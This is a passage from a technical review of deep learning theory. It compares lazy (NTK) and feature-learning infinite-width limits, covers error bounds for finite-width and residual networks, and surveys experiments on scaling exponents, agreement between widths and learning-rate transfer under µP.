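The 1/N expansion becomes less accurate as the number of training examples, P, grows, and a larger γ0 does not remove this problem. The error on each example fluctuates with a variance of order 1/N, so the total variance across the training set is of order P/N. Bordelon and Pehlevan found this growth in two-layer linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, even though they held the total size of the labels fixed. Increasing γ0 reduced the variance, but the leading-order result still broke down once P was comparable to N. When every training input is new, the input dimension replaces P in this scaling.

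The ratio P/N also limited the series around the lazy limit for orthogonal inputs and labels of ±1. Starting from the mean-field limit therefore removes the restriction to weak feature learning, but does not by itself allow the number of examples P to grow with the width N. That would require a limit in which P and N grow together. For rich training, Bordelon and Pehlevan leave this limit to future work.

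Their most realistic test used six-layer convolutional networks with γ0 = 0.2, trained on CIFAR-10. Wider networks learned faster and performed better, even when the outputs of eight networks were averaged. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so finite width must also shift the mean behavior. The fitted training speed changed in proportion to 1/N in wide networks, as expected at leading order, but departed from this relationship at widths below about 100. On a smaller subset of the images, the relationship fitted well at all widths, which again suggests that the departure is due to the amount of data.

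Calculating these corrections for a realistic problem is infeasible. With P examples and T time steps, the matrix of second derivatives has about P⁴T⁴ entries, or 10²⁴ for 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps. The derivation also follows the standards of physics rather than mathematical proof, and Bordelon and Pehlevan note that a rigorous version would need further assumptions. For large networks, the expansion is useful in practice because it gives the form of the correction. One can train at several widths, check that the results are linear in 1/N, and extrapolate to infinite width.

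### Deep residual networks

Residual networks have error bounds of a different form. In Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, each of L blocks adds a small update to a signal h with D entries:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + (1/(LN)) Σⱼ φ(h(ℓ − 1), zⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

Here φ(h, z) is the contribution of one unit with weights z, such as a neuron or an attention head, and N is the number of units per block. If the average over units were exact, this would be Euler's method for solving a differential equation in L steps, which has an error of order 1/L. Replacing the exact average with N random units in each block adds a sampling error. These errors are independent from block to block at the start, so they average out over all LN units. The total error is of order

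1/L + 1/√(LN).

Training makes the units depend on each other, which could prevent the averaging. Chizat uses a coupling argument to prove that the rate still holds after any fixed number of gradient steps, with constants that depend on D and on the total training time. An earlier bound had 1/√N in place of 1/√(LN), so for L = N = 100 the sampling term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With the new bound, increasing depth alone is enough to reach the limit, even with one unit per block.

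Chizat also tracks D for blocks with one hidden layer. With a residual scale of √D/(LN), D at most proportional to N, and a cap on the size of the gradients, the error is of order

1/L + √(D/(LN)).

If N = D, which is roughly true of practical architectures, the sampling term is 1/√L. Adding blocks then improves the bound, but widening the network at fixed L does not.

The constants can be small in practice. Chizat trained residual networks with D = 10 on ten examples for 100 gradient steps, which brought the loss close to zero. The output error, measured against a network with 1,000 blocks of 1,000 units, followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LN). By this formula, a network with 100 blocks needs only seven units per block for an error of 0.01, where the outputs are of order one. The coefficients come from a fit to one small problem, but they show that a worst-case constant can be far from the real one.

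The same analysis covers a lazy limit of residual networks. Multiplying the blocks by a large factor α makes each unit respond linearly to changes in its weights, though the network as a whole remains nonlinear in them. The error is then of order

1/α + 1/L + α/√(LN).

A larger α reduces the error from linearization but amplifies the random initial weights. The best compromise is α = (LN)^(1/4), which leaves an error of order (LN)^(−1/4). For L = N = 100, the terms that involve α add up to 0.2, while the sampling error in the feature-learning limit is 0.01, so the feature-learning limit has the smaller error bound here.

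Yao and colleagues also give convergence rates for their depth-µP limit. They prove that the squared difference between a finite network and the limit is at most of order 1/N + 1/L at the start of training. Under their nondegeneracy assumption, they prove that finite depth causes an error of order 1/L during training. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, the measured error was consistent with 1/L + 1/N.

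The theory is less complete for deep networks without residual connections. Bordelon and Pehlevan cite proofs of convergence at a rate of 1/√N, but for deep networks these proofs need a probability distribution over the couplings between adjacent layers. DMFT's kernel description is easier to work with, but its error estimate comes from the nonrigorous 1/N expansion.

### Three degrees of control

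A limit can lie outside the expansion around the lazy limit and still be controlled, but the support for that control varies:

| Approximation | Rate | Support for the rate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer mean-field limit, fixed time | 1/√N | Proof | Exponential in training time |
| The same limit, all times, if the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−6) | 1/√N for the output | Proof | Exponential in smoothness and in the time before the loss falls |
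| DMFT, fixed P and training time | Variance and mean shift of order 1/N | Physics derivation and experiments | Computable for small problems |
| Residual networks with 1/(LN) scaling | 1/L + 1/√(LN) | Proof and experiments | Depends on D and training time; small in one test |
| Depth-µP during training | 1/L + 1/N | Proof for the depth term, experiments for both | Not known in general |

The mean-field limit of two-layer networks and the limits of deep residual networks are controlled in principle. In practice, one can state the error of a particular network in advance only for small problems, in which the 1/N correction is computable and P is well below N. For a network of realistic size, the evidence has to come from training at several widths or depths and checking that the differences shrink at the predicted rate.

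These error bounds don't cover approximations made after taking the limit, such as the Gaussian closure for adaptive kernels. The coupling argument also relies on averages over many neurons, so it doesn't bound the error when a few specialized neurons determine the output.

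## Which description fits networks of realistic size?

The proven error bounds are too large to show how well any of these theories describes a practical network, so comparing the theories requires experiments. The early experiments, from 2020 to 2022, mostly tested the fixed kernel of the lazy limit on small images. Later ones tested whether networks that learn features behave similarly at different widths, and some used language models.

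### Trained networks and their infinite-width kernels

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the exact kernel of its lazy limit. One was fully connected, with three layers of width 2,048. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, and differed only near the output. One flattened its final feature maps into a vector, while the other averaged them over all image positions, which is called pooling. Computing a kernel for the pooled network took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

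The baseline was training with a small learning rate and no weight decay, which keeps a network close to the lazy limit. Lee and colleagues also averaged the outputs of 64 baseline networks, and separately tuned the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time. The test accuracies under 1/√N scaling were:

| Network | Baseline | Average of 64 | Tuned | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
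| Convolutional, flattened | 61% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81% | 85% | 82% | 77% |

The fully connected kernel beat single networks even after tuning, but averaging over initializations closed the gap. Most of the finite network's disadvantage therefore comes from random variation rather than a worse kernel.

The flattened convolutional network gained the most from tuning. In its lazy limit, applying the same weights at every image position has no effect on the kernel's predictions. Lee and colleagues checked this by shifting the test images. A wide version of the network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network, while a narrower version trained with weight decay lost much less.

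The pooled network beat its kernel in every version. But whitening the images, which evens out their variance across directions, brought the kernel's accuracy to within two points of the network's. Accuracy on one data set of one size is therefore an unreliable way to compare them.

These results also bear on the gaps of about 30 points that Chizat and colleagues found between normal and lazy training. When Lee and colleagues linearized their pooled network, it reached only about 70% test accuracy and failed to fit the training data, even after more than ten million steps. They traced this to pooling, which makes the kernel's eigenvalues so unequal that training becomes about a thousand times slower. The exact infinite-width kernel avoids this slow training, and its gap to the baseline network was only four points.

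### When lazy training does better

In the comparison by Geiger and colleagues, lazy training mostly worked better for fully connected networks, and feature learning worked better for a convolutional one. Two of their eight combinations of network, data and optimizer were exceptions. With a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, neither regime was clearly better.

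The other exception depends on the data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a fully connected network did better in the lazy regime, but feature learning did slightly better when Geiger and colleagues kept only the ten directions along which the images vary most.

They also separated the effect of width from that of richness. At fixed γ0, averaging 10 to 20 networks gave nearly the same test error at every width, so individual wide networks did better than narrow ones mainly because they varied less between initializations. If the output scale α is fixed instead, wider networks are lazier, so the best width is finite for a task that benefits from feature learning. This is probably one reason the flattened network of Lee and colleagues did best at an intermediate width.

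All eight comparisons used about 10,000 training examples, and the result can depend on that number. In a follow-up with a convolutional network on MNIST, the same group found that test error fell as P^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and P^(−1/2) with feature learning, where P is the number of training examples. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data in the lazy regime and four times as much with feature learning.

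### Error as a function of data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used such exponents as their main test. They argued that exponents are more stable than the ranking of two methods, which can flip with the size of the data set or the training settings.

They trained the network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The network had four convolutional layers and a final dense layer. Its first layer had 64 channels, and they varied that number to change the width. They used 1/√N scaling and the same optimizer for the network and its kernels so that all of them would agree at infinite width. The last column of the table omits a small correction in their fits for the network's limited capacity.

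| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the 64-channel network before training | 0.185 | 42 times |

The finite networks improved much faster with more data than either kernel. On a second task, deciding whether a photographed house number is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the initial kernel. For a fixed data set, the network's error first fell as the width grew, then rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel.

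The learning rate mattered more than most of the theory suggests. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, and dividing it by ten lowered it to 0.262. At a thousandth of the original rate, the exponent was 0.204, slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel. Much of the network's advantage at this width may therefore depend on large steps, which theories of gradient flow leave out. However, the network did not need large steps on a synthetic task, where the label was the product of two signs hidden in noise. There it still beat both kernels with steps so small that reducing them further did not change its error.

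Vyas and colleagues confirmed that the kernel at the end of training reproduces the network's performance if it is refitted to the same number of examples. But no fixed kernel followed the network's learning curve. When they fitted the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 examples to data sets of different sizes, its learning curve had an exponent of only 0.103. The kernel from 64,000 examples made fewer errors, but its exponent was 0.097. A theory of the network's learning curve therefore has to predict how the kernel improves with the amount of data.

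### A test of the corrected kernel

In the same experiments, Vyas and colleagues directly tested an expansion around the starting weights. They added the second-order term of the Taylor series to the linearized network and trained the resulting model, but it still did not reach the original network's exponent. They concluded that theories in which the higher-order analogues of the NTK stay fixed, including that of Roberts and Yaida, may not explain practical networks.

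This is evidence against a quadratic model, but it only partly tests the first position. At order 1/N, the consistent theory also has a cubic term, which this model lacked. The network also used ReLU, for which Roberts and Yaida say their theory of training does not work. The depth-to-width ratio does not explain the failure, because with five layers and 64 channels in the first, it was about 0.08, below the 0.1 they give as the upper end for successful networks.

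The 1,024-channel network is harder to reconcile with the view that L/N alone measures distance from the lazy limit. Its ratio is about 0.005, below GPT-3's 0.008, yet its exponent was no closer to the kernel's than the 16-channel network's was. Vyas and colleagues point out that equivalence with the kernel requires the width to be much larger than the number of training examples, while practical networks nearly always have more examples than neurons per layer. The solvable linear network raises the same concern, because its series stopped converging when P exceeded N.

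### When the kernel changes

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied when a network's initial kernel stops describing it well. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At a chosen time, they replaced the network with its linearization around the current weights and continued training. Switching at the start gives lazy training, while switching later gives a kernel method whose kernel already contains some of what the network has learned.

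Within three to four epochs (passes through the training data), the learned kernel's error was at most a third of the initial kernel's. After 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, switching to the linearized network no longer reduced accuracy. The kernel changed rapidly for two to three epochs and then more slowly, at a roughly constant speed.

Fort and colleagues also compared the linearized network with a full network that continued training at a very low learning rate. The full network still did better when the switch came in the first few epochs, but the two performed about equally when it came later. Large steps therefore cannot explain all of the early difference.

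A linear description can thus work well late in training if it starts from weights the network has already learned. This doesn't show that expanding around the initial kernel works, because a theory would first have to predict how the network reaches those weights.

Vyas and colleagues disputed the idea of a fast phase followed by a slow one. In their experiments, the kernel barely improved for about 140 training steps, or half an epoch. After that, its error fell along a straight line on log-log axes, with no sign of a slowdown. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of axes. For example, an error that falls as 1/√t halves between epochs 1 and 4, then takes until epoch 16 to halve again. On ordinary axes this looks like a burst followed by a plateau, although the same law holds throughout. Vyas and colleagues describe their results as compatible with the earlier measurements. Under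 either description, the kernel changes too much for the initial one to describe the trained network.

### A formula for faster learning

The 2022 experiments showed that networks can have better exponents than their kernels, but not when this happens or how large the improvement is. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, derived both from a solvable model, a two-layer linear network acting on the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK. Training can change how strongly the network weights these functions but cannot create new ones. The exponents describe how the loss falls with training time t when every example is new, so training longer also means using more data.

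A lazy network takes time of about 1/λ to learn the part of the target along a kernel eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. Suppose the parts with eigenvalues below λ contribute about λ^β to the loss. At time t, the parts with eigenvalues below 1/t are still unlearned, so the loss is about t^(−β). When β is small, the task is hard because much of the target lies along eigenfunctions that the kernel learns slowly.

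With feature learning, let the loss fall as t^(−β′). If β′ is below one, the error persists long enough to keep the features growing, and Bordelon and colleagues find that the kernel grows as t^(1−β′). Multiplying the kernel by a factor has the same effect as training longer by that factor, so the network progresses as if the time were t^(2−β′). Its loss is then t^(−β(2−β′)). Setting β(2 − β′) equal to β′ gives

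β′ = 2β/(1 + β) for β < 1, and β′ = β for β ≥ 1.

For β = 0.5, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67. Reducing the loss tenfold then takes about 32 times as long, compared with 100 times in the lazy limit. For very hard tasks, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent. For easy tasks with β above one, it can reduce the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

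Slow feature learning only delays the improvement. In this model, γ is the speed at which the features change, and the new exponent applies after a time of about γ^(−1/(1−β′)), which is γ^(−3) for β = 0.5. At γ = 0.1 this is 1,000 units of time. The lazy limit is therefore accurate for any fixed training time if γ is small enough, but for hard tasks it gives the wrong long-term behavior at every positive γ. The same conflict between small richness and long training appeared in the catapult example.

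Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on nonlinear networks trained under µP. For four-layer networks of width 512 and targets defined on a circle, they could adjust β through the target or the activation function, and the predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones. The formula also fitted convolutional networks trained on a large synthetic version of MNIST. On CIFAR-5m, the loss first followed the prediction, but rich networks later improved faster than predicted, possibly because they learned features that are not combinations of the initial ones, which the model does not allow.

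The lazy kernel is still useful here because the formula takes β from the spectrum of the initial kernel. The formula also implies that an architecture with a better exponent than another in the lazy limit also has a better one when features are learned. The results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with this, since their three architectures ranked in the same order as kernels and as tuned networks, though the ranking was by accuracy rather than exponent.

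### Agreement between widths

Under the second position, sufficiently wide networks should behave alike if the scaling preserves feature learning. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tested this on several architectures and data sets. Early in training on fresh data, wide networks had identical loss curves, and their predictions agreed on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, networks of realistic width continued to agree throughout training.

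The agreement extended to internal representations, the distribution of preactivations, and effects of large learning rates, such as the edge of stability. This is stronger evidence than similar accuracy, because two networks can have the same error rate while making different mistakes. The agreement suggests that a theory of the infinite-width limit could also describe what happens inside these networks.

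The agreement was weaker on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and in language modeling. The differences between widths grew during training. One cause was random variation between initializations. Its variance falls as one over the width, and averaging over several networks removes it. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* calls this second effect the "bias of narrower width".

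Geiger and colleagues had found no such bias in 2020, when averaged networks of different widths performed about equally. But their networks fitted a fixed set of 10,000 images, while a language model has far more to learn than its width allows. The solvable model of Bordelon and colleagues may explain why the bias appears late. For a model of size N, the finite-size error starts as a correction of order 1/N. After long training, the remaining error comes from the part of the target that the model is too small to represent. This error falls as a power of N that depends on the data, and for hard tasks the power can be smaller than one.

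Under the usual scaling laws, language models reach a lower loss as their number of parameters grows. If these models had already converged to an infinite-width limit, making them wider would no longer help. The limit therefore seems to describe their early training well but their final loss less accurately.

Agreement between widths is also an indirect test of the theory, because it shows that the networks are approaching some common behavior but not that anyone can calculate it. Solving the DMFT equations for ImageNet or a language model takes too much computation, so direct comparisons with predicted kernels remain limited to small problems.

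### Learning rates that carry over

The best-known use of µP, reusing a narrow network's learning rate in a wide one, gives another way to compare widths. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines this transfer to mean that η_N, the best learning rate at width N, approaches a positive constant as N grows.

Modern language models are mostly trained with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient so that each weight moves by a similar amount at each step. If each of the N weights into a hidden-layer neuron moves by η in a coordinated direction, the neuron's preactivation changes by about ηN. The learning rate for these weights must therefore shrink as 1/N to keep the change at order one. For example, a base rate found at width 128 would be divided by 96 at width 12,288. The constant in the definition is the base rate before this division.

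Several recent results support the method, with qualifications:

- *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found nearly perfect transfer under µP. The best rate at width 128 was essentially optimal for wider networks too.
- *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied transformers in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The best rate stayed almost constant, with a slight upward drift as the width grew.
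- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that, according to recent research, transfer works mainly in the early stages of training. Extending it to later stages requires adjustments to the weight decay.

According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, and it covers linear networks. For the nonlinear networks used in practice, the evidence for transfer comes from experiments and scaling arguments.

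### Transfer and closeness to the limit

If the loss at every learning rate approaches a limiting curve with a single lowest point, the best rate must approach a constant. Closeness to an infinite-width limit therefore implies transfer, but the reverse does not follow. Suppose the final loss is

ℓ(N) + (log₁₀ η − log₁₀ η*)²,

where ℓ(N) is 3.0 at width 128 and 2.5 at width 8,192. The best learning rate is η* at both widths, so transfer is perfect, although the narrow network's loss is far from that of the wide one. The curve is also flat near its minimum. A learning rate that is 20% too high raises the loss by only 0.006, so transfer can look perfect even if the optimum moves a little.

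*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* proposes that something similar happens in real networks. It splits the loss into a leading part that hardly changes with width and a residual that depends only weakly on the learning rate. The leading part determines the best learning rate, even if the residual still changes as the network gets wider. The measurements agreed with this. Transfer would then show that some aspects of training have converged, but not necessarily the whole loss.

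The experiments on mixtures of experts weaken the inference further. They included a simpler scheme that applies the µP rules to each subnetwork but leaves the router unchanged. Learning rates transferred about as well under this scheme, even though it has no theoretical guarantee of feature learning. A lazy network could in principle show transfer too, because at large width its kernel is fixed and so is the best learning rate for a given number of steps.

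Transfer does support the choice of scaling, as Yang and Hu's earlier measurements of the largest usable learning rate did. But a rule that keeps updates at the right size can pass such tests even if the network's loss is not close to its infinite-width value. Agreement in loss curves and individual predictions is better evidence that a network is close to the infinite-width limit, and for language models this agreement is incomplete.

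### Has the theory succeeded?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) takes an optimistic view of these results. It lists five kinds of evidence that a theory is emerging. One is the usefulness of simplifying limits, including the lazy and rich limits of infinite width, which it compares to the limit of infinitely many particles in physics. Another is progress in understanding training settings, with µP as an example. The authors want the theory to predict averages accurately rather than provide worst-case guarantees, and they expect it to fail for some small or specially constructed networks.

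By that standard, the large constants in the error bounds matter less than the measured agreement between networks of different widths. But the standard also requires the theory to predict quantities in advance. The exponents predicted by Bordelon and colleagues come closest to meeting it, since they follow from the initial kernel and can be shown wrong by experiment, as they were late in training on CIFAR-5m.

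*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, accepts µP as the notable practical success but doubts how much credit the theory deserves. It argues that engineers could find such scaling rules by experiment or from toy models, and reports that the engineers its author spoke to had not found the academic theory useful for large language models. The count for Adam above supports part of this criticism because it gives the scaling of a hidden layer without solving for the infinite-width limit. The success of µP is therefore better evidence for the scaling argument than for the detailed equations of the limit.

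A commenter on the review suggests instead that if a sophisticated theory of training still has trouble explaining the best language models, the missing part may be a theory of their data. The experiments above also suggest that the data matters, since removing most directions from the MNIST images changed which regime did better.

### Is the question well posed?

Dmitry and Lauren argue that it "doesn't make sense" to ask whether real models are in the Gaussian-process (lazy) regime or the mean-field regime, because the distinction applies to infinitely wide networks. Theorems that place a finite network in one regime require it to be enormously wide compared with its training data, and no real model is that wide. They argue that one can instead show that a particular mechanism in a finite network also exists in one of the limits.

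Their examples are MNIST and modular addition. They describe MNIST as Gaussian-process-like because clustering and linear regression work fairly well on it. On modular addition, the known lazy methods only memorize the training examples, whereas the mean-field limit accounts for the trigonometric method that trained networks use. By the same reasoning, a large model could contain mechanisms of both kinds.

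Fully connected networks did better on MNIST in the lazy regime, but the convolutional network of Geiger and colleagues learned faster from additional data when its features changed. Whether a task looks lazy therefore also depends on the architecture and the amount of data, which is another reason not to assign a regime to a whole model or data set.

Experiments can still answer narrower questions despite this objection. A researcher can choose one quantity, such as the error on new images or the response of a particular group of neurons, and measure how it changes as the width grows at fixed γ0 and as γ0 falls at fixed width. If the quantity stays constant as the width grows but changes as γ0 falls, the feature-learning limit describes it better than the lazy limit does. In a language model, the answer could differ between the loss early in training, which is nearly the same at different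 widths, and the loss at the end, which varies with width.
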